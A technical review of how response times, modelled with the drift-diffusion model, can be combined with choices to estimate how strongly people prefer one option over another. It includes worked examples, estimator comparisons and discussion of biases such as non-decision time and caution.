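The 0.367 seconds in the third row is the average non-decision time that Li and colleagues estimated for 31 people choosing snacks, so an analyst who skips the correction could lose most of the gap. When the right amount to subtract is uncertain, subtracting too little is safer, because subtracting too much distorts the gap about twice as much for an error of the same size.

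B stays ahead of A in every row. When we compare several flats with the same alternative, a constant delay compresses strong preferences more than weak ones but never reverses their order. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found that their method identified the best option about equally well with uncorrected response times. They conclude that not knowing the non-decision time has minimal impact, which is true for finding a favourite but, as the table shows, not for measuring how far ahead it is.

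We can estimate the non-decision time from the same data if some questions are hard enough that she doesn't always choose the same option. Suppose she chooses D over E in 75% of trials, with an average response time of 1.31 seconds and a variance of 0.53. The log odds give $bv = \frac12\log 3 = 0.55$. A constant delay does not change the variance, and in the DDM the variance is proportional to $b^4$ for a fixed value of $bv$. The observed variance therefore implies a barrier of $b = 1$ and a drift of $v = 0.55$. The average decision time should then be 0.91 seconds, which leaves 0.40 seconds of non-decision time.

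This calculation needs many answers. If we overestimate the variance by 40%, we overestimate the barrier by only about 9%, but our estimate of the non-decision time falls by nearly 0.2 seconds.

If we know the non-decision time but not the barrier, we can estimate $v$ by multiplying the ratio, which estimates $v/b$, by half the log odds, which estimate $bv$, and taking the square root. Li and colleagues tested a version of this, based on work by Chiong and colleagues, and found it less consistent than the plain ratio. Our example suggests why. With the repair for unanimous choices, half the log odds are 1.83 for both flats, so the square roots are 1.91 and 2.34 and B's lead falls to 0.42. The choices contain no information about the lead, so including them dilutes the information from the times.

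### Utilities that depend on features

So far each pair has its own estimate. If utility is a weighted sum of features, such as size and rent, answers about different pairs can all contribute to the same weights. Let $x$ be the list of differences in features between two options and $\theta$ the list of weights, so that the drift is $x^\top\theta$, the sum of each difference times its weight. Li and colleagues calculate the ratio of summed choices to summed times for every pair and fit a linear regression of these ratios on the feature differences:

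$$\frac{\hat\theta}{b} = \Big(\sum_x n_x\,xx^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_x n_x\,x\,\frac{\sum_i z_{x,i}}{\sum_i t_{x,i}},$$

where $n_x$ is the number of answers about the pair. Without times, the usual method is logistic regression, which has no closed formula and has to search for the best weights step by step.

Suppose our flat-hunter cares only about size, and A is 20 square metres larger than C and B is 30 square metres larger. If we measure size in steps of 10 square metres, the regression divides $20\times2\times2.0 + 20\times3\times2.99$ by $20\times4 + 20\times9$, which gives a weight of 1.00 per step, with a standard error of about 0.10. We can now use this weight to predict her choices between flats of other sizes.

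Maximising the likelihood gives a slightly different estimate when several pairs share the same weights:

$$\hat\theta = b\Big(\sum_i t_i\,x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i z_i\,x_i.$$

Each answer now counts in proportion to the time it took, whereas the regression weights every answer equally. Weighting by time makes sense because, as we saw, the information an answer carries about the drift equals the average decision time. The two estimates are practically the same in the size example, but the difference matters when we mix near-ties with easy questions.

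Suppose A and B are tied, both lie 3 above C, and we ask about each of the three pairs equally often. We estimate a separate utility for each flat and want to know how A compares with B. With a barrier of 1, the methods need the following numbers of answers to each question for a standard error of 0.2:

| Method | Answers to each question |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | 25 |
| Ratio regression, according to Li and colleagues' upper bound | 51 |
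| Ratio regression, exact | 28 |
| Maximum likelihood with times | 22 |

Here, logistic regression on choices alone estimates the preference between A and B better than the ratio regression does. The direct comparison of A with B is the most precise, but the ratio regression gives a third of the weight to the noisier indirect comparison through C. Logistic regression gives the indirect comparison almost no weight, because unanimous choices provide very little information about the strength of a preference. Maximum likelihood with choices and times weights the indirect comparison according to its precision.

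Li and colleagues first suspected that choices alone might do better when most questions are hard, because their upper bound on the variance treats every question as if it were as quick as the quickest one. In the final version, they say only that comparing this bound with the variance for choices alone can't show which method is better. Our example shows that choices alone can do better, but this is because the regression gives quick and slow questions the same weight, not because the questions are hard. If all three flats were tied, all the methods would need the same number of answers. Weighting by time solves the regression's problem.

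The same ratio is also useful outside regression. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that must adapt to a new person from examples in their input. It proves that choices alone do not make this adaptation possible for every new person, and adds response times to give the model a target that is linear in the person's weights.

### The quadratic loss

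Echenique and colleagues start from a loss function, a measure of how badly a candidate set of parameters fits the data. For each answer, let $g$ be the model's prediction for the average choice divided by the average decision time. Their loss is the average over all answers of

$$\frac{t}{2}\,g^2 - z\,g.$$

For a single answer, the loss is smallest at $g = z/t$. One answer is too noisy to be much use, so the method finds the parameters that minimise the average loss over all the pairs. In the DDM, $g = v/b$, and multiplying the loss by $-b^2$ gives $bzv - v^2t/2$, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on the drift. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood.

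With unlimited data, the loss of any candidate exceeds the loss of the true parameters by

$$\tfrac12\,E\big[\,\bar t\,(g - g^*)^2\,\big],$$

where $\bar t$ is the average decision time for a pair, $g^*$ is the true ratio, and the average $E$ is over pairs. This can't be negative, so no candidate does better than the truth. The calculation uses only the averages of the choices and times, and it doesn't matter how either of them is distributed. If no candidate gives the right ratios, the method finds the one whose ratios come closest, with the slow questions counting most.

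For a drift that is linear in the features, Echenique and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any number of answers $n$. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary guess, adjusts the weights a little after each answer, and reports the average of all the guesses along the way. The expected squared error in the drift, averaged over pairs, is at most

$$\frac{8}{n+1}\sqrt{1+b^2D^2\|\theta\|^2}\,\left(\frac{d}{b^2} + 2D^2\|\hat\theta_0-\theta\|^2\right).$$

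Here $d$ is the number of features, $D$ is the largest difference in features between two options, $\hat\theta_0$ is the first guess, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector of weights. The guarantee holds even when two features almost always move together. If larger flats nearly always cost more, we may be unable to separate the weight on size from the weight on rent, but we can still predict the drift for the flats on the market. Standard results give a much slower rate in such cases.

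The bound is too loose for planning an experiment. Suppose only size matters, its weight is 1, the barrier is 1, half the pairs differ by one step and half by three, and our first guess is zero. To guarantee a typical error of 0.2 in the drift, the theorem requires about 12,000 answers, while the Fisher information suggests that about 67 would do. Li and colleagues prove a similarly loose guarantee for single pairs. At a drift of 2, it requires about 2,750 answers to ensure an error below 0.4 with 95% probability, although about 52 should be enough.

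Echenique and colleagues also use their theorem to work out how many answers are needed to predict which option someone prefers. If the two options in every pair are at least some fixed margin apart, the number needed to be wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new pairs grows as $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ in the best earlier results they cite. Those results use no response times and assume much less about how people make mistakes, so the comparison is not quite even. When the drift is not linear in the features, the guarantee weakens to an excess loss of order $\log n/\sqrt n$ for typical models, and the search for the best parameters may get stuck at a poor solution.

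### Beyond the simple DDM

In the simple DDM, the evidence always starts halfway between the barriers. A person's starting point might instead vary across trials, sometimes a little closer to one barrier and sometimes to the other. The likelihood then depends on the distribution of starting points and becomes hard to calculate, but Echenique and colleagues prove that the ratio still equals $v/b$ as long as the starting points average zero.

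We can see why by averaging the evidence at the moment of choice. It is either $+b$ or $-b$, so its average is $b$ times the average choice. It is also the sum of the starting point, the drift times the decision time, and the noise. The noise averages zero, and so does the starting point, which leaves

$$b\,E[z] = v\,E[t].$$

By the same argument, the ratio fails if she starts closer to one barrier or if the barriers shrink over time. If she always starts a fifth of the way towards the flat on the left and the barrier is 1, two flats she likes equally will appear to differ by about 0.21. Randomly swapping the sides makes the starting bias towards each flat average zero. If the barriers shrink, slow answers end at a lower barrier than quick ones. The ratio then divides the drift by a smaller number on hard questions, which makes weak preferences look stronger relative to strong ones.

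The loss also works for race models, in which each option has its own running total and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. Echenique and colleagues derive the ratio for a version where starting distances and speeds follow log-normal distributions. Race models can handle choices among more than two options, but finding the best parameters is harder because the loss may have several local minima.

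### Predicting people's choices about money

Echenique and colleagues applied their method to an existing experiment in which 100 people chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and ten dollars later. They fitted separate models to each person's first 100 choices and used them to predict the remaining 40 or so:

| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| DDM, choices and times | 6.3% |
| DDM, choices alone | 7.5% |
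| Log-normal race model, choices and times | 12.2% |

The first two rows differ by about one wrong prediction for every two people. That is a modest gain, but after 100 choices from each person, the times could add little. The choice of model mattered more, since the DDM without times did better than the race model with them.

Response times had more effect on the estimated discount factors, which measure how much of its value money keeps when it is delayed. Including response times in the model raised the estimate for almost 90% of participants. Echenique and colleagues consider the higher estimates more credible because the model that produced them also predicted choices better.

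Echenique and colleagues also report that about 95% of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the model's prediction. They take this as a sign of accuracy, but it may be a sign of inaccuracy. In a DDM with a barrier of 1 and drifts between 0 and 3, only about 76% to 83% of decision times lie within one standard deviation of their average. If 95% do, the model probably predicts too much variation. Non-decision time could be the reason. A constant delay would raise the average response time without making the real times more variable. Because they chose the barrier that best matched that average, the delay would also raise the barrier and, with it, the predicted spread.

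### Finding the best option before time runs out

An online shop or a robot that learns from its user has limited time with each person. Li and colleagues therefore set a time budget in seconds and measure how often a method recommends the wrong option when time runs out. They adapt an existing algorithm, Generalized Successive Elimination, which divides the budget into phases. In each phase, it chooses a mix of questions, asks them until the phase's time is up, estimates the weights and drops the options with the lowest estimated utilities.

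With 17 snacks and a budget of 100 seconds, for example, the algorithm might keep a sixth of the options after each phase. It then needs two phases, and the first reduces the 17 snacks to three. Reserving ten seconds per phase for overruns leaves 40 seconds for each phase. If an answer takes one second, the first phase has time for about 40 questions, little more than two per snack. Each phase estimates the weights only from its own answers.

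The algorithm can choose the mix of questions in two ways. The first minimises the largest uncertainty about the difference between any two surviving options, treating all questions as equally informative apart from their features. The second favours questions on which the person has a weak preference, because the choices on those questions are the informative ones. It guesses which questions these are from the previous phase's estimate.

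Response times make this guess much less important. Without them, an analyst learns almost nothing from easy questions, and so has to know the person's preferences fairly well to avoid wasting her time. With them, the information in an answer is the average decision time multiplied by $xx^\top$, so a second of deciding about a pair yields $xx^\top$ whatever her preferences are. If we allocate seconds of decision time instead of questions, we can calculate the best allocation before she answers anything. Non-decision time complicates this a little because it makes easy questions somewhat less informative per second. Li and colleagues' algorithm allocates questions rather than decision time, so it does not take full advantage of this property.

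The earlier simulations with scaled features used ten random options with five features each. Each method had 50 questions and no time limit. The mix of questions that favoured weak preferences was even chosen using the true weights. This helped the method that used only choices when preferences were moderately strong, but when they were very strong, hardly any questions were informative. The method that also used decision times still did better.

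Li and colleagues then built simulations from three existing experiments. They fitted a DDM to each participant, with the following results:

| Participants | Task | Options in the simulation | Barrier, mean and range | Non-decision time, mean and range | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Choose between gambles, each over two foods | 31 to 95 | 1.44 (0.72 to 2.47) | 0.75 s (0.21 to 1.92) | 250 to 5,000 s |
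| 31 | Accept a snack or keep a fixed reference snack | 17 | 1.10 (0.76 to 1.40) | 0.37 s (0.14 to 0.49) | 50 to 300 s |
| 39 | Choose between two snacks | 21 | 1.34 (0.75 to 2.19) | 0.64 s (0.39 to 1.22) | 150 to 500 s |

Li and colleagues ran the algorithm 300 times for each participant, method and budget, and recorded how often it recommended the wrong option. In all three sets, adding decision times to the first mix of questions led to fewer errors than using choices alone. Both made fewer errors than the mix that favoured weak preferences, which relied on uncertain estimates and used more of the budget on each question. They plot the error rates of all participants but give no averages, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

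In the simulations, the participants supplied only the parameters, and the fitted DDM generated the answers. Those answers therefore followed exactly the equation that the estimator relies on. The experiment on money is the stronger test in this respect, because it tested predictions of choices that people actually made. In the two snack simulations, Li and colleagues also tuned some settings separately for each method, which is fair to all of them but requires trial runs that a real shop may not have.

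### Whether easy questions save time

As we saw, timed easy questions do not give more information per second about a single utility difference, contrary to the claim by Li and colleagues. Their final paper says only that questions with weak preferences take longer and so may give less information for the time spent. The simulation with the reference snack measures single differences, since each snack has its own utility and only one question can measure it.

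For the weight on a feature, we can check the claim by fixing the time available. Suppose each extra step in size is worth 1 to our flat-hunter, her barrier is 1, and her non-decision time is half a second. We have one minute:

| Difference in size | Answers in a minute | Standard error of the weight, with times | Standard error, choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 48 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 2 steps | 61 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
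| 3 steps | 72 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Here the claim holds, but only with response times. Without them, the largest difference is the worst choice.

But a question can also be easy because of something we aren't trying to measure. Suppose the flats differ by one step in size and we already know how much she cares about rent. The standard error after a minute rises from 0.17 to 0.20 if the larger flat is so cheap that the drift is 3, and falls to 0.16 if it is just expensive enough to make the two flats equally attractive.

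The best question combines a large difference in size with a rent that cancels it out. When the sizes differ by three steps and the options are tied, the standard error after a minute is 0.05, lower than for the easy question with the same difference in size. This question doesn't require response times, because at a tie the choices contain all the information. But to ask it, we must already know roughly how she trades size against rent, which is often what we are trying to find out.

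If we don't know the weight on rent, we can estimate the exchange rate between size and rent from near-ties, and how strongly she cares about both from easy questions. The exchange rate is enough to rank the flats. When time is limited, it is therefore sensible to start with large differences and timed answers and, as the estimates improve, to move towards near-ties in which large differences in size and rent offset each other.

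### What fuller models cost

The ratio estimator needs very little computation. For each pair, we keep two running totals. For a model with $d$ features, we update a $d\times d$ matrix after every answer and solve $d$ linear equations. This is fast enough that we can choose the next question while the person waits.

The standard alternative is Bayesian fitting, which starts from a range of plausible values for every parameter and uses the data to narrow it down. Li and colleagues consider these methods too slow for interactive systems. They are slow partly because the density of decision times at zero drift, $\varphi(t)$, is an infinite series. We could ignore it above because it doesn't depend on the drift, but it does depend on the barrier and shifts with the non-decision time. To estimate either of them from the full distribution of times, the program must evaluate the series for every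 answer, typically at thousands of trial parameter values. The fit gives us the barrier, the non-decision time and the uncertainty about all the parameters together. Li and colleagues used Bayesian fitting to obtain the barriers and non-decision times for their simulations, where speed did not matter.

Some Bayesian models do not use the DDM's density. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, split each response time into a latency, during which a person recognises the items, and a decision time that depends on the utilities and on how engaged the person is. They estimate these quantities for each user. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) links the difference in value between two options to the response time through other distributions, such as the gamma. These models are easier to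 adapt to slow decisions that do not fit the DDM, but their estimates of preference strength depend on how the analyst chooses to link utilities to response times.

Li and colleagues describe work by Shvartsman and colleagues (2024) that relaxes the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features. It models utility as a Gaussian process, a flexible curve or surface about which we assume little more than that similar options have similar utilities. This could represent a flat-hunter who values the twentieth extra square metre less than the first. To keep the calculation manageable, Shvartsman and colleagues approximate the distribution of choices and times by matching its moments, such as the mean and variance. The work needed for exact calculations with Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of data points, so 1,000 points take about 1,000 times as much work as 100. Shvartsman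 and colleagues deal only with estimation, and Li and colleagues leave the use of their method for choosing questions under a time budget to future research.

The time-weighted estimate suits a short interactive session with a few known features. A Bayesian fit is better when we have a day to analyse a finished experiment and need the actual sizes of the utility gaps, because it estimates the non-decision time along with the other parameters.

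## Checking that response times measure preference strength

Every estimate that uses response times assumes that people answer faster when they like one option much better than the other. To check this, we need a measure of preference strength that doesn't come from response times. Researchers have estimated preference strength from people's choices on many questions, and they have also asked people how strongly they feel.

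### Preferences recovered from times alone

Konovalov and Krajbich analysed choices about risk, delayed money and sharing. They used each person's choices to estimate one number, such as how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, or how steeply the person discounts delayed money. They also found, for each question, the value of that number at which someone would be indifferent between the two options. For example, a person who discounts money at a daily rate $k$ values 40 dollars in 30 days at $40/(1+30k)$ dollars today, so she is indifferent between that and 25 dollars today if her $k$ is 0.02. The further her $k$ is from 0.02, the stronger her preference on this question should be. In every data set, people were slowest on the questions where they were closest to indifference.

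The harder test is to infer preference strength from response times. In one experiment, all 61 participants were first asked whether they would accept an even chance of winning 12 dollars or losing 7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who answered faster tended to be more loss-averse over all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). If the data are roughly normal, comparing the response times of two randomly chosen people from this group would correctly identify the more loss-averse one about 65% of the time. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was similar (0.41) but not statistically significant.

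The ranking improved with a few more questions. In each of their other data sets, Konovalov and Krajbich picked the four to ten questions with the most lopsided answers and kept only the people who gave the popular answer to all of them. Those people's median response times had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.84 with the estimates from each person's full set of choices.

They also tried inferring preferences from response times alone. We can't tell which option someone prefers from a single time, but we can from two if we make one of the options more attractive the second time. Suppose Anne and Bob both take 5 seconds to choose between 25 dollars today and 40 dollars in two weeks. When we raise the later amount to 50 dollars, Anne takes 6 seconds and Bob takes 4. The change made the decision harder for Anne and easier for Bob, so she must have been leaning towards the money today, and he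 towards waiting.

To apply this idea to many noisy answers, Konovalov and Krajbich fitted a drift-diffusion model (DDM) to the times alone. They also tried a much simpler method, which takes the slowest tenth of a person's answers and averages the indifference values of those questions. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the estimates from choices:

| Task | People | Questions each | Time limit | Correlation, DDM | Correlation, slowest tenth |
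|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles with losses | 39 | 276 | None | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Money now or later | 41 | 216 | 3 s | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Sharing, when the other person gets more | 30 | 48 | 10 s | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Sharing, when the other person gets less | 30 | 72 | 10 s | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The simple method did better in all four rows of the table, perhaps partly because the DDM there used the same barrier and non-decision time for everyone. When Konovalov and Krajbich fitted these separately for each person, three of the correlations rose, to between 0.53 and 0.74, but the one for the 48-question task fell to 0.09. They also had to exclude people whose parameters they couldn't estimate reliably, including 16 of the 39 in the analysis of delayed money.

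The simple method works because slow answers are more informative than quick ones. In a DDM with a barrier of 1, 11% of decisions between equally good options take longer than 2 units of time, but only 0.3% do when the drift is 2, so a decision that slow is about 38 times as likely at a tie. A decision within 0.3 units is only about two and a half times as likely at a drift of 2 as at a tie. However, the method can't produce an estimate outside the range of the questions, and it pulls estimates for people with extreme preferences towards the middle.

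These correlations show that response times and choices indicate the same preferences, but not that times improve on choices, because choices are the standard of comparison. To test for an improvement, we need to predict choices that weren't used to fit the model. Konovalov and Krajbich cite Clithero (2018), who used the DDM to improve such predictions for food, and we saw a modest improvement in the reanalysis of choices about money.

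Response times can also show which choices are more reliable. Konovalov and Krajbich split each person's choices at that person's median response time. The slower half matched the person's estimated preferences less often than the faster half: 80% versus 89% for gambles, 71% versus 79% for delayed money, and about six percentage points less in both sharing tasks. In the gamble and delayed-money tasks, people saw every question twice. When they changed their answer about a gamble, their first answer had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds when they didn't change it. For delayed money, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

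Slower choices were still less reliable after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the estimated utility difference. The simple DDM does not predict this, because the choice and the response time are independent for a given drift. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that the same question may be harder for someone at some times than at others, or that people start out leaning towards the kind of option they usually choose, which makes the opposite choice slower.

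### What observers infer from hesitation

People also seem to take faster choices as a sign of stronger preferences. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (2021), Gates, Callaway and colleagues showed 415 participants videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls. The participants rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (neutral) to 50. Each extra second lowered the rating by 2.9 points, from about 36 at 3 seconds to 19 at 9 seconds. About a tenth of participants gave the maximum rating regardless of the time taken.

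In another experiment, 478 participants were given the same kind of problem as in our example of the three flats. They saw someone choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, and had to predict that person's choice between B and C. On a scale where 50 means both choices are equally likely, their average prediction was 58 in favour of C. When the person instead chose B over A quickly and C over A slowly, the average was 65 in favour of B. The DDM that Gates and colleagues fitted predicts the same confidence in both cases, so people seem to find it easier to compare two winners than two losers. When the choices alone showed which option the person preferred, the average prediction was between 72 and 75.

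Gates and colleagues also told participants whether the person in the video was being careful or careless. A quick answer from a careful person should indicate an especially strong preference, because it takes strong evidence to reach a high barrier quickly. Participants inferred stronger preferences from careful people and from quick answers. The model also predicts that response time should matter more when the person is careful. This effect was not significant with videos or written descriptions, and it was small and barely significant with choices made over text messages. Many participants also misjudged the person's mood. In the text-message version, only a quarter of participants reliably recognised the careless person as careless.

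The people in the videos were following a script, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the observers were right. The experiments do show that people draw conclusions from others' hesitation, which gives anyone who is bargaining a reason to control their own. Gates and colleagues describe an earlier bargaining experiment by Konovalov and Krajbich in which players inferred their opponents' preferences from response times and changed their own behaviour accordingly.

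### Asking people how strongly they feel

A more direct way to measure preference strength is to ask people. Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond choice*, had 138 people make 100 choices between lotteries, one of which they then played for real money. Participants moved a slider towards the lottery they preferred, and the label changed from "slightly better" to "very much better" as they moved it further.

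Participants tended to state stronger preferences when the improvement was larger. In one comparison, they rated how strongly they preferred a 15% chance of £16 to a 15% chance of £15, and later a 15% chance of £25 to the same £15 lottery. Of 68 people, 35 stated a stronger preference when the prize was £25, 32 chose the same category both times and one stated a weaker preference. All eight comparisons of this kind were significant at the 1% level.

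Like response times, ratings can distinguish stronger preferences from weaker ones when nearly everyone makes the same choice. In one group, 93% preferred an even chance of £25 or £12 to a 60% chance of £25, and 90% preferred a 50% chance of £12 to a 10% chance of £25. Expected utility theory implies that the difference in utility between the two options is the same in both pairs. The choices gave little reason to doubt this, but the average rating on an eight-point scale was 2.2 points from the 4.5 midpoint for the first pair and 0.9 for the second.

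Ratings have their own faults. People aren't paid for rating accurately, and many participants stopped moving the slider just after the label changed. Some also confused how strongly they preferred a lottery with how sure they were that it was better. For example, £16 is obviously better than £15 at the same odds, but not much better. Participants pushed the slider all the way 1,359 times, and 883 of these were in pairs where one lottery was at least as good in every respect and better in some.

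We should expect the same confusion in response times. If the flat-hunter sees two flats that are identical except that one costs a pound less, she can choose the cheaper one immediately. Her speed would make a weak preference look strong.

Butler and colleagues also found that when two options are compared through a third, the choice of the third can change which one looks better. They used two lotteries, a long shot with a 25% chance of £40 and a safer bet with a 90% chance of £10. When participants compared each lottery with £8 for certain, they rated the long shot more favourably on average. When they compared each with £4 for certain, they rated the safer bet more favourably, by a larger margin. With £4 instead of £8, the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants shifted towards the safer bet, and those of 10 shifted towards the long shot. When asked to choose directly between the lotteries,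 75% preferred the safer bet.

The safer bet resembles a certain payment, so participants could easily see how much better or worse it was than the payment. Their ratings of the long shot changed much less. If response times follow the same pattern, the gap between A and B that we infer from "A or C?" and "B or C?" depends on which C we use, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with at least one other flat in place of C.

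### How the inference fails, and in which direction

A response time can change for many reasons that have nothing to do with preference strength. The table below shows how far some of them would mislead an analyst who uses the ratio of choices to decision times and assumes a barrier of 1. The true utility difference is 2, a tie takes one second on average, and we have enough answers to ignore chance:

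| What happens | Estimated difference | She picks the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2.00 | 98% |
| The question takes half a second longer to read | 0.98 | 98% |
| She is distracted for five seconds on one answer in ten | 0.98 | 98% |
| She is tired and takes 0.2 s longer to read and press the key | 1.41 | 98% |
| She deliberately waits for a second | 0.65 | 98% |
| She is twice as cautious as usual | 1.00 | 99.97% |
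| Time pressure halves her barrier | 4.00 | 88% |
| Out of habit, she starts a fifth of the way towards the better option | 2.51 | 99% |
| Out of habit, she starts a fifth of the way towards the worse option | 1.64 | 96% |
| She clicks at random after 0.2 s on one answer in five | 1.81 | 89% |

Delays before or after the decision make preferences look weaker but don't change the choices. The simplest way to account for differences in reading time is to show the options first and start the clock when the participant says she has read them. An occasional long distraction distorts the estimates as much as an extra half second on every answer, so we should set a maximum plausible response time before looking at the results.

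When someone chooses between two flats, a complicated question can take her longer to read and can also slow the rate at which she collects evidence, called the drift. If the drift is lower, her choices and response times will both indicate a weaker preference than she has, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. To detect it, we would have to ask about the same two flats in a simpler format.

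Caution is easier to detect because it makes answers slower but more consistent. We can therefore estimate a separate barrier for important questions, provided that some of them are close enough that she sometimes picks each option. Without this correction, we will infer that she has the weakest preferences about the flats that matter most to her. Time pressure has the opposite effect to caution.

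Missed deadlines can also distort response times. Konovalov and Krajbich excluded the 2.6% of trials in which people failed to choose between money now and money later within three seconds. Most of these were probably close decisions, and excluding them makes close decisions look faster than they are. Even so, response times in that task agreed with choices at least as well as in the tasks that allowed more time, so a strict deadline doesn't necessarily make response times unusable.

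Fatigue may make her preferences look weaker by slowing her reading, as in the table, or stronger by making her less careful, which lowers the barrier. Practice also makes people faster as a session goes on. This is a particular problem when we choose each question based on earlier answers, because the later questions are then closer to ties and should take longer to answer. Konovalov and Krajbich left their adaptive experiment out of their analysis of response times alone for this reason. With a fixed set of questions, we can randomize their order for each person.

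A single random click looks like a strong preference because it is fast. Random clicks distort the ratio less over many answers, since clicks for one option cancel out clicks for the other. Habit is harder to average out, and swapping the options between the left and right of the screen corrects a bias towards the left but not a habit of choosing the cheaper flat.

Whether people deliberately delay a choice depends on what they have to gain. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that customers could use their response times to hide how much they value a product. A buyer who wants a discount might hesitate over a flat she loves, and someone who wants to appear decisive might hurry. Konovalov and Krajbich also note that taking a long time in the voting booth could reveal dissent in a town where nearly everyone supports the same candidate. Times collected without people's knowledge are harder to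 fake, but people may object to being timed in secret because their times could reveal views they want to keep private, as with the voter.

### Fast answers are not necessarily intuitive ones

Some researchers treat quick choices as intuitive and slow ones as the result of deliberation. On this view, if people give money away faster than they keep it, that would suggest generosity is intuitive. Gates and colleagues raise the objection that differences in preference strength can produce the same pattern, citing a 2015 critique by Krajbich, Bartling, Hare and Fehr and later work.

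Suppose someone answers two kinds of question equally often. In one, the generous option is much better for her (a drift of 2), and in the other, the selfish option is slightly better (a drift of 0.5). With a barrier of 1, her generous choices take 0.58 units of time on average and her selfish choices take 0.91. If the selfish option is instead much better in the first kind and the generous option slightly better in the second, the two averages swap. She uses the same process throughout, so an experimenter could make either generosity or selfishness look intuitive by choosing different questions.

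The objection also applies to those who use response times to measure strength of preference. Konovalov and Krajbich observe that one researcher may interpret a long response time as a sign that the person is well informed, and another as a sign that she has no evidence either way. People may follow a rule on some questions and weigh evidence on others. We can separate these explanations only by varying the strength of preference and checking whether response times change with it. If a person's generous choices remain faster when she finds the generous and selfish options equally attractive, a leaning towards generosity explains the difference better than strength of preference does.

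### When people don't know how far apart the options are

In Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's model in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, the flat-hunter has to learn both which flat is better and by how much. Her barrier therefore falls over time, which changes what we can infer from her choice.

With unit noise, the odds that she picks the better option when she answers at time $t$ are

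$$e^{2v\,b(t)},$$

where $b(t)$ is the height of the barrier at that moment. If the barrier is constant, quick and slow answers to the same question are equally reliable. If it falls, slow answers are less reliable, and if it rises, they are more reliable. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this holds in both directions, so the accuracy of her answers at different times reveals the slope of the barrier.

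Their working paper gives an approximate formula for the best barrier. With their simulation parameters, a person facing a utility difference of 0.2 picks the better option 73% of the time if she answers at time 1, 60% if she answers at time 4 and 55% if she answers at time 9. The question is the same in all three cases, so the drop in accuracy is not due to later answers coming from harder questions.

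A slow answer is therefore still good evidence that the flats are close, but it tells us little about which is better. We can take this into account in the estimate. For a known barrier, the same steps that gave us the ratio of choices to times now give

$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,b(t_i)}{\sum_i t_i}.$$

Each choice counts in proportion to the height of the barrier when she made it. If the barrier falls from 1.2 at half a second to 0.6 at two seconds, a choice made at half a second counts twice as much as one made at two seconds. The response times in the denominator don't need this adjustment.

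Response times can also mislead us when we compare different kinds of decision. Fudenberg and colleagues expect someone to spend longer choosing between two apartments than between two lunches, even if the utility difference is the same. Apartments vary more, so she has more to learn before she can rule out a large difference. In their approximate formula, doubling the standard deviation of her initial beliefs about each option raises the barrier at time 1 from 5 to 8. If we ignored this, we would wrongly conclude that she has weaker preferences about where to live than about what to eat.

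But people may not stop at the best moment. Gates and colleagues describe experiments in which participants, who had a fixed total time and earned money for each choice, spent too long on close decisions with little at stake. They earned more when the researchers imposed a cutoff. Assuming optimal stopping also does little to restrict the barrier. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the penalty for thinking longer can change over time in any way, almost any barrier is optimal for some penalty, so we have to learn the barrier from data.

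Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies in which slower choices were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when the experimenter rewarded speed. One explanation they offer is that people under pressure stop at arbitrary moments and choose whichever option the evidence favors so far. With a drift of 1, someone who stops after a quarter of a unit of time would be right 69% of the time, and someone who stops after 4 units would be right 98% of the time. But if when people stop doesn't depend on the evidence, their response times contain no information about how strong their preferences are.

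### A test of the drift-diffusion model

We can test whether any barrier at all would make the DDM fit. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, show that the data for a single pair leave only one candidate for the drift and the barrier. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that she chooses A when she answers at time $t$, and define the imbalance of her choices at that time as

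$$I(t) = \big(2p(t)-1\big)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}.$$

If $\bar I$ is the average of this imbalance over all her answers and $\bar T$ is her average decision time, the drift and barrier must be

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\bar I}{2\bar T}}, \qquad b(t) = \frac{1}{2v}\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}.$$

We then simulate a DDM with this drift and barrier. If the simulated times have a different distribution from the real ones, no DDM with constant drift can have produced the data. (Anyone who programs the test should keep the factors of 2, which the preprint leaves out of its section on estimation. Without them, the drift and the barrier both come out 41% too high.)

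Suppose the flat-hunter has answered "A or B?" many times, with these results:

| Decision time | Share of answers | Average time | Chooses A | Implied barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.55 s | 40% | 0.3 s | 88% | 1.42 |
| 0.55 to 1.2 s | 35% | 0.8 s | 78% | 0.90 |
| Over 1.2 s | 25% | 2.0 s | 62% | 0.35 |

The average imbalance is 0.88 and the average time is 0.90 seconds, so the implied drift is 0.70. The barrier falls over time, as it should if she is learning how far apart the flats are. But evidence with a drift of 0.70 would reach a barrier of 1.42 within 0.55 seconds only about 15% of the time, and she gave 40% of her answers that quickly. Even allowing for the coarse time bands, the DDM doesn't fit. She may like A much more on some days than on others, which would produce many quick, consistent answers.

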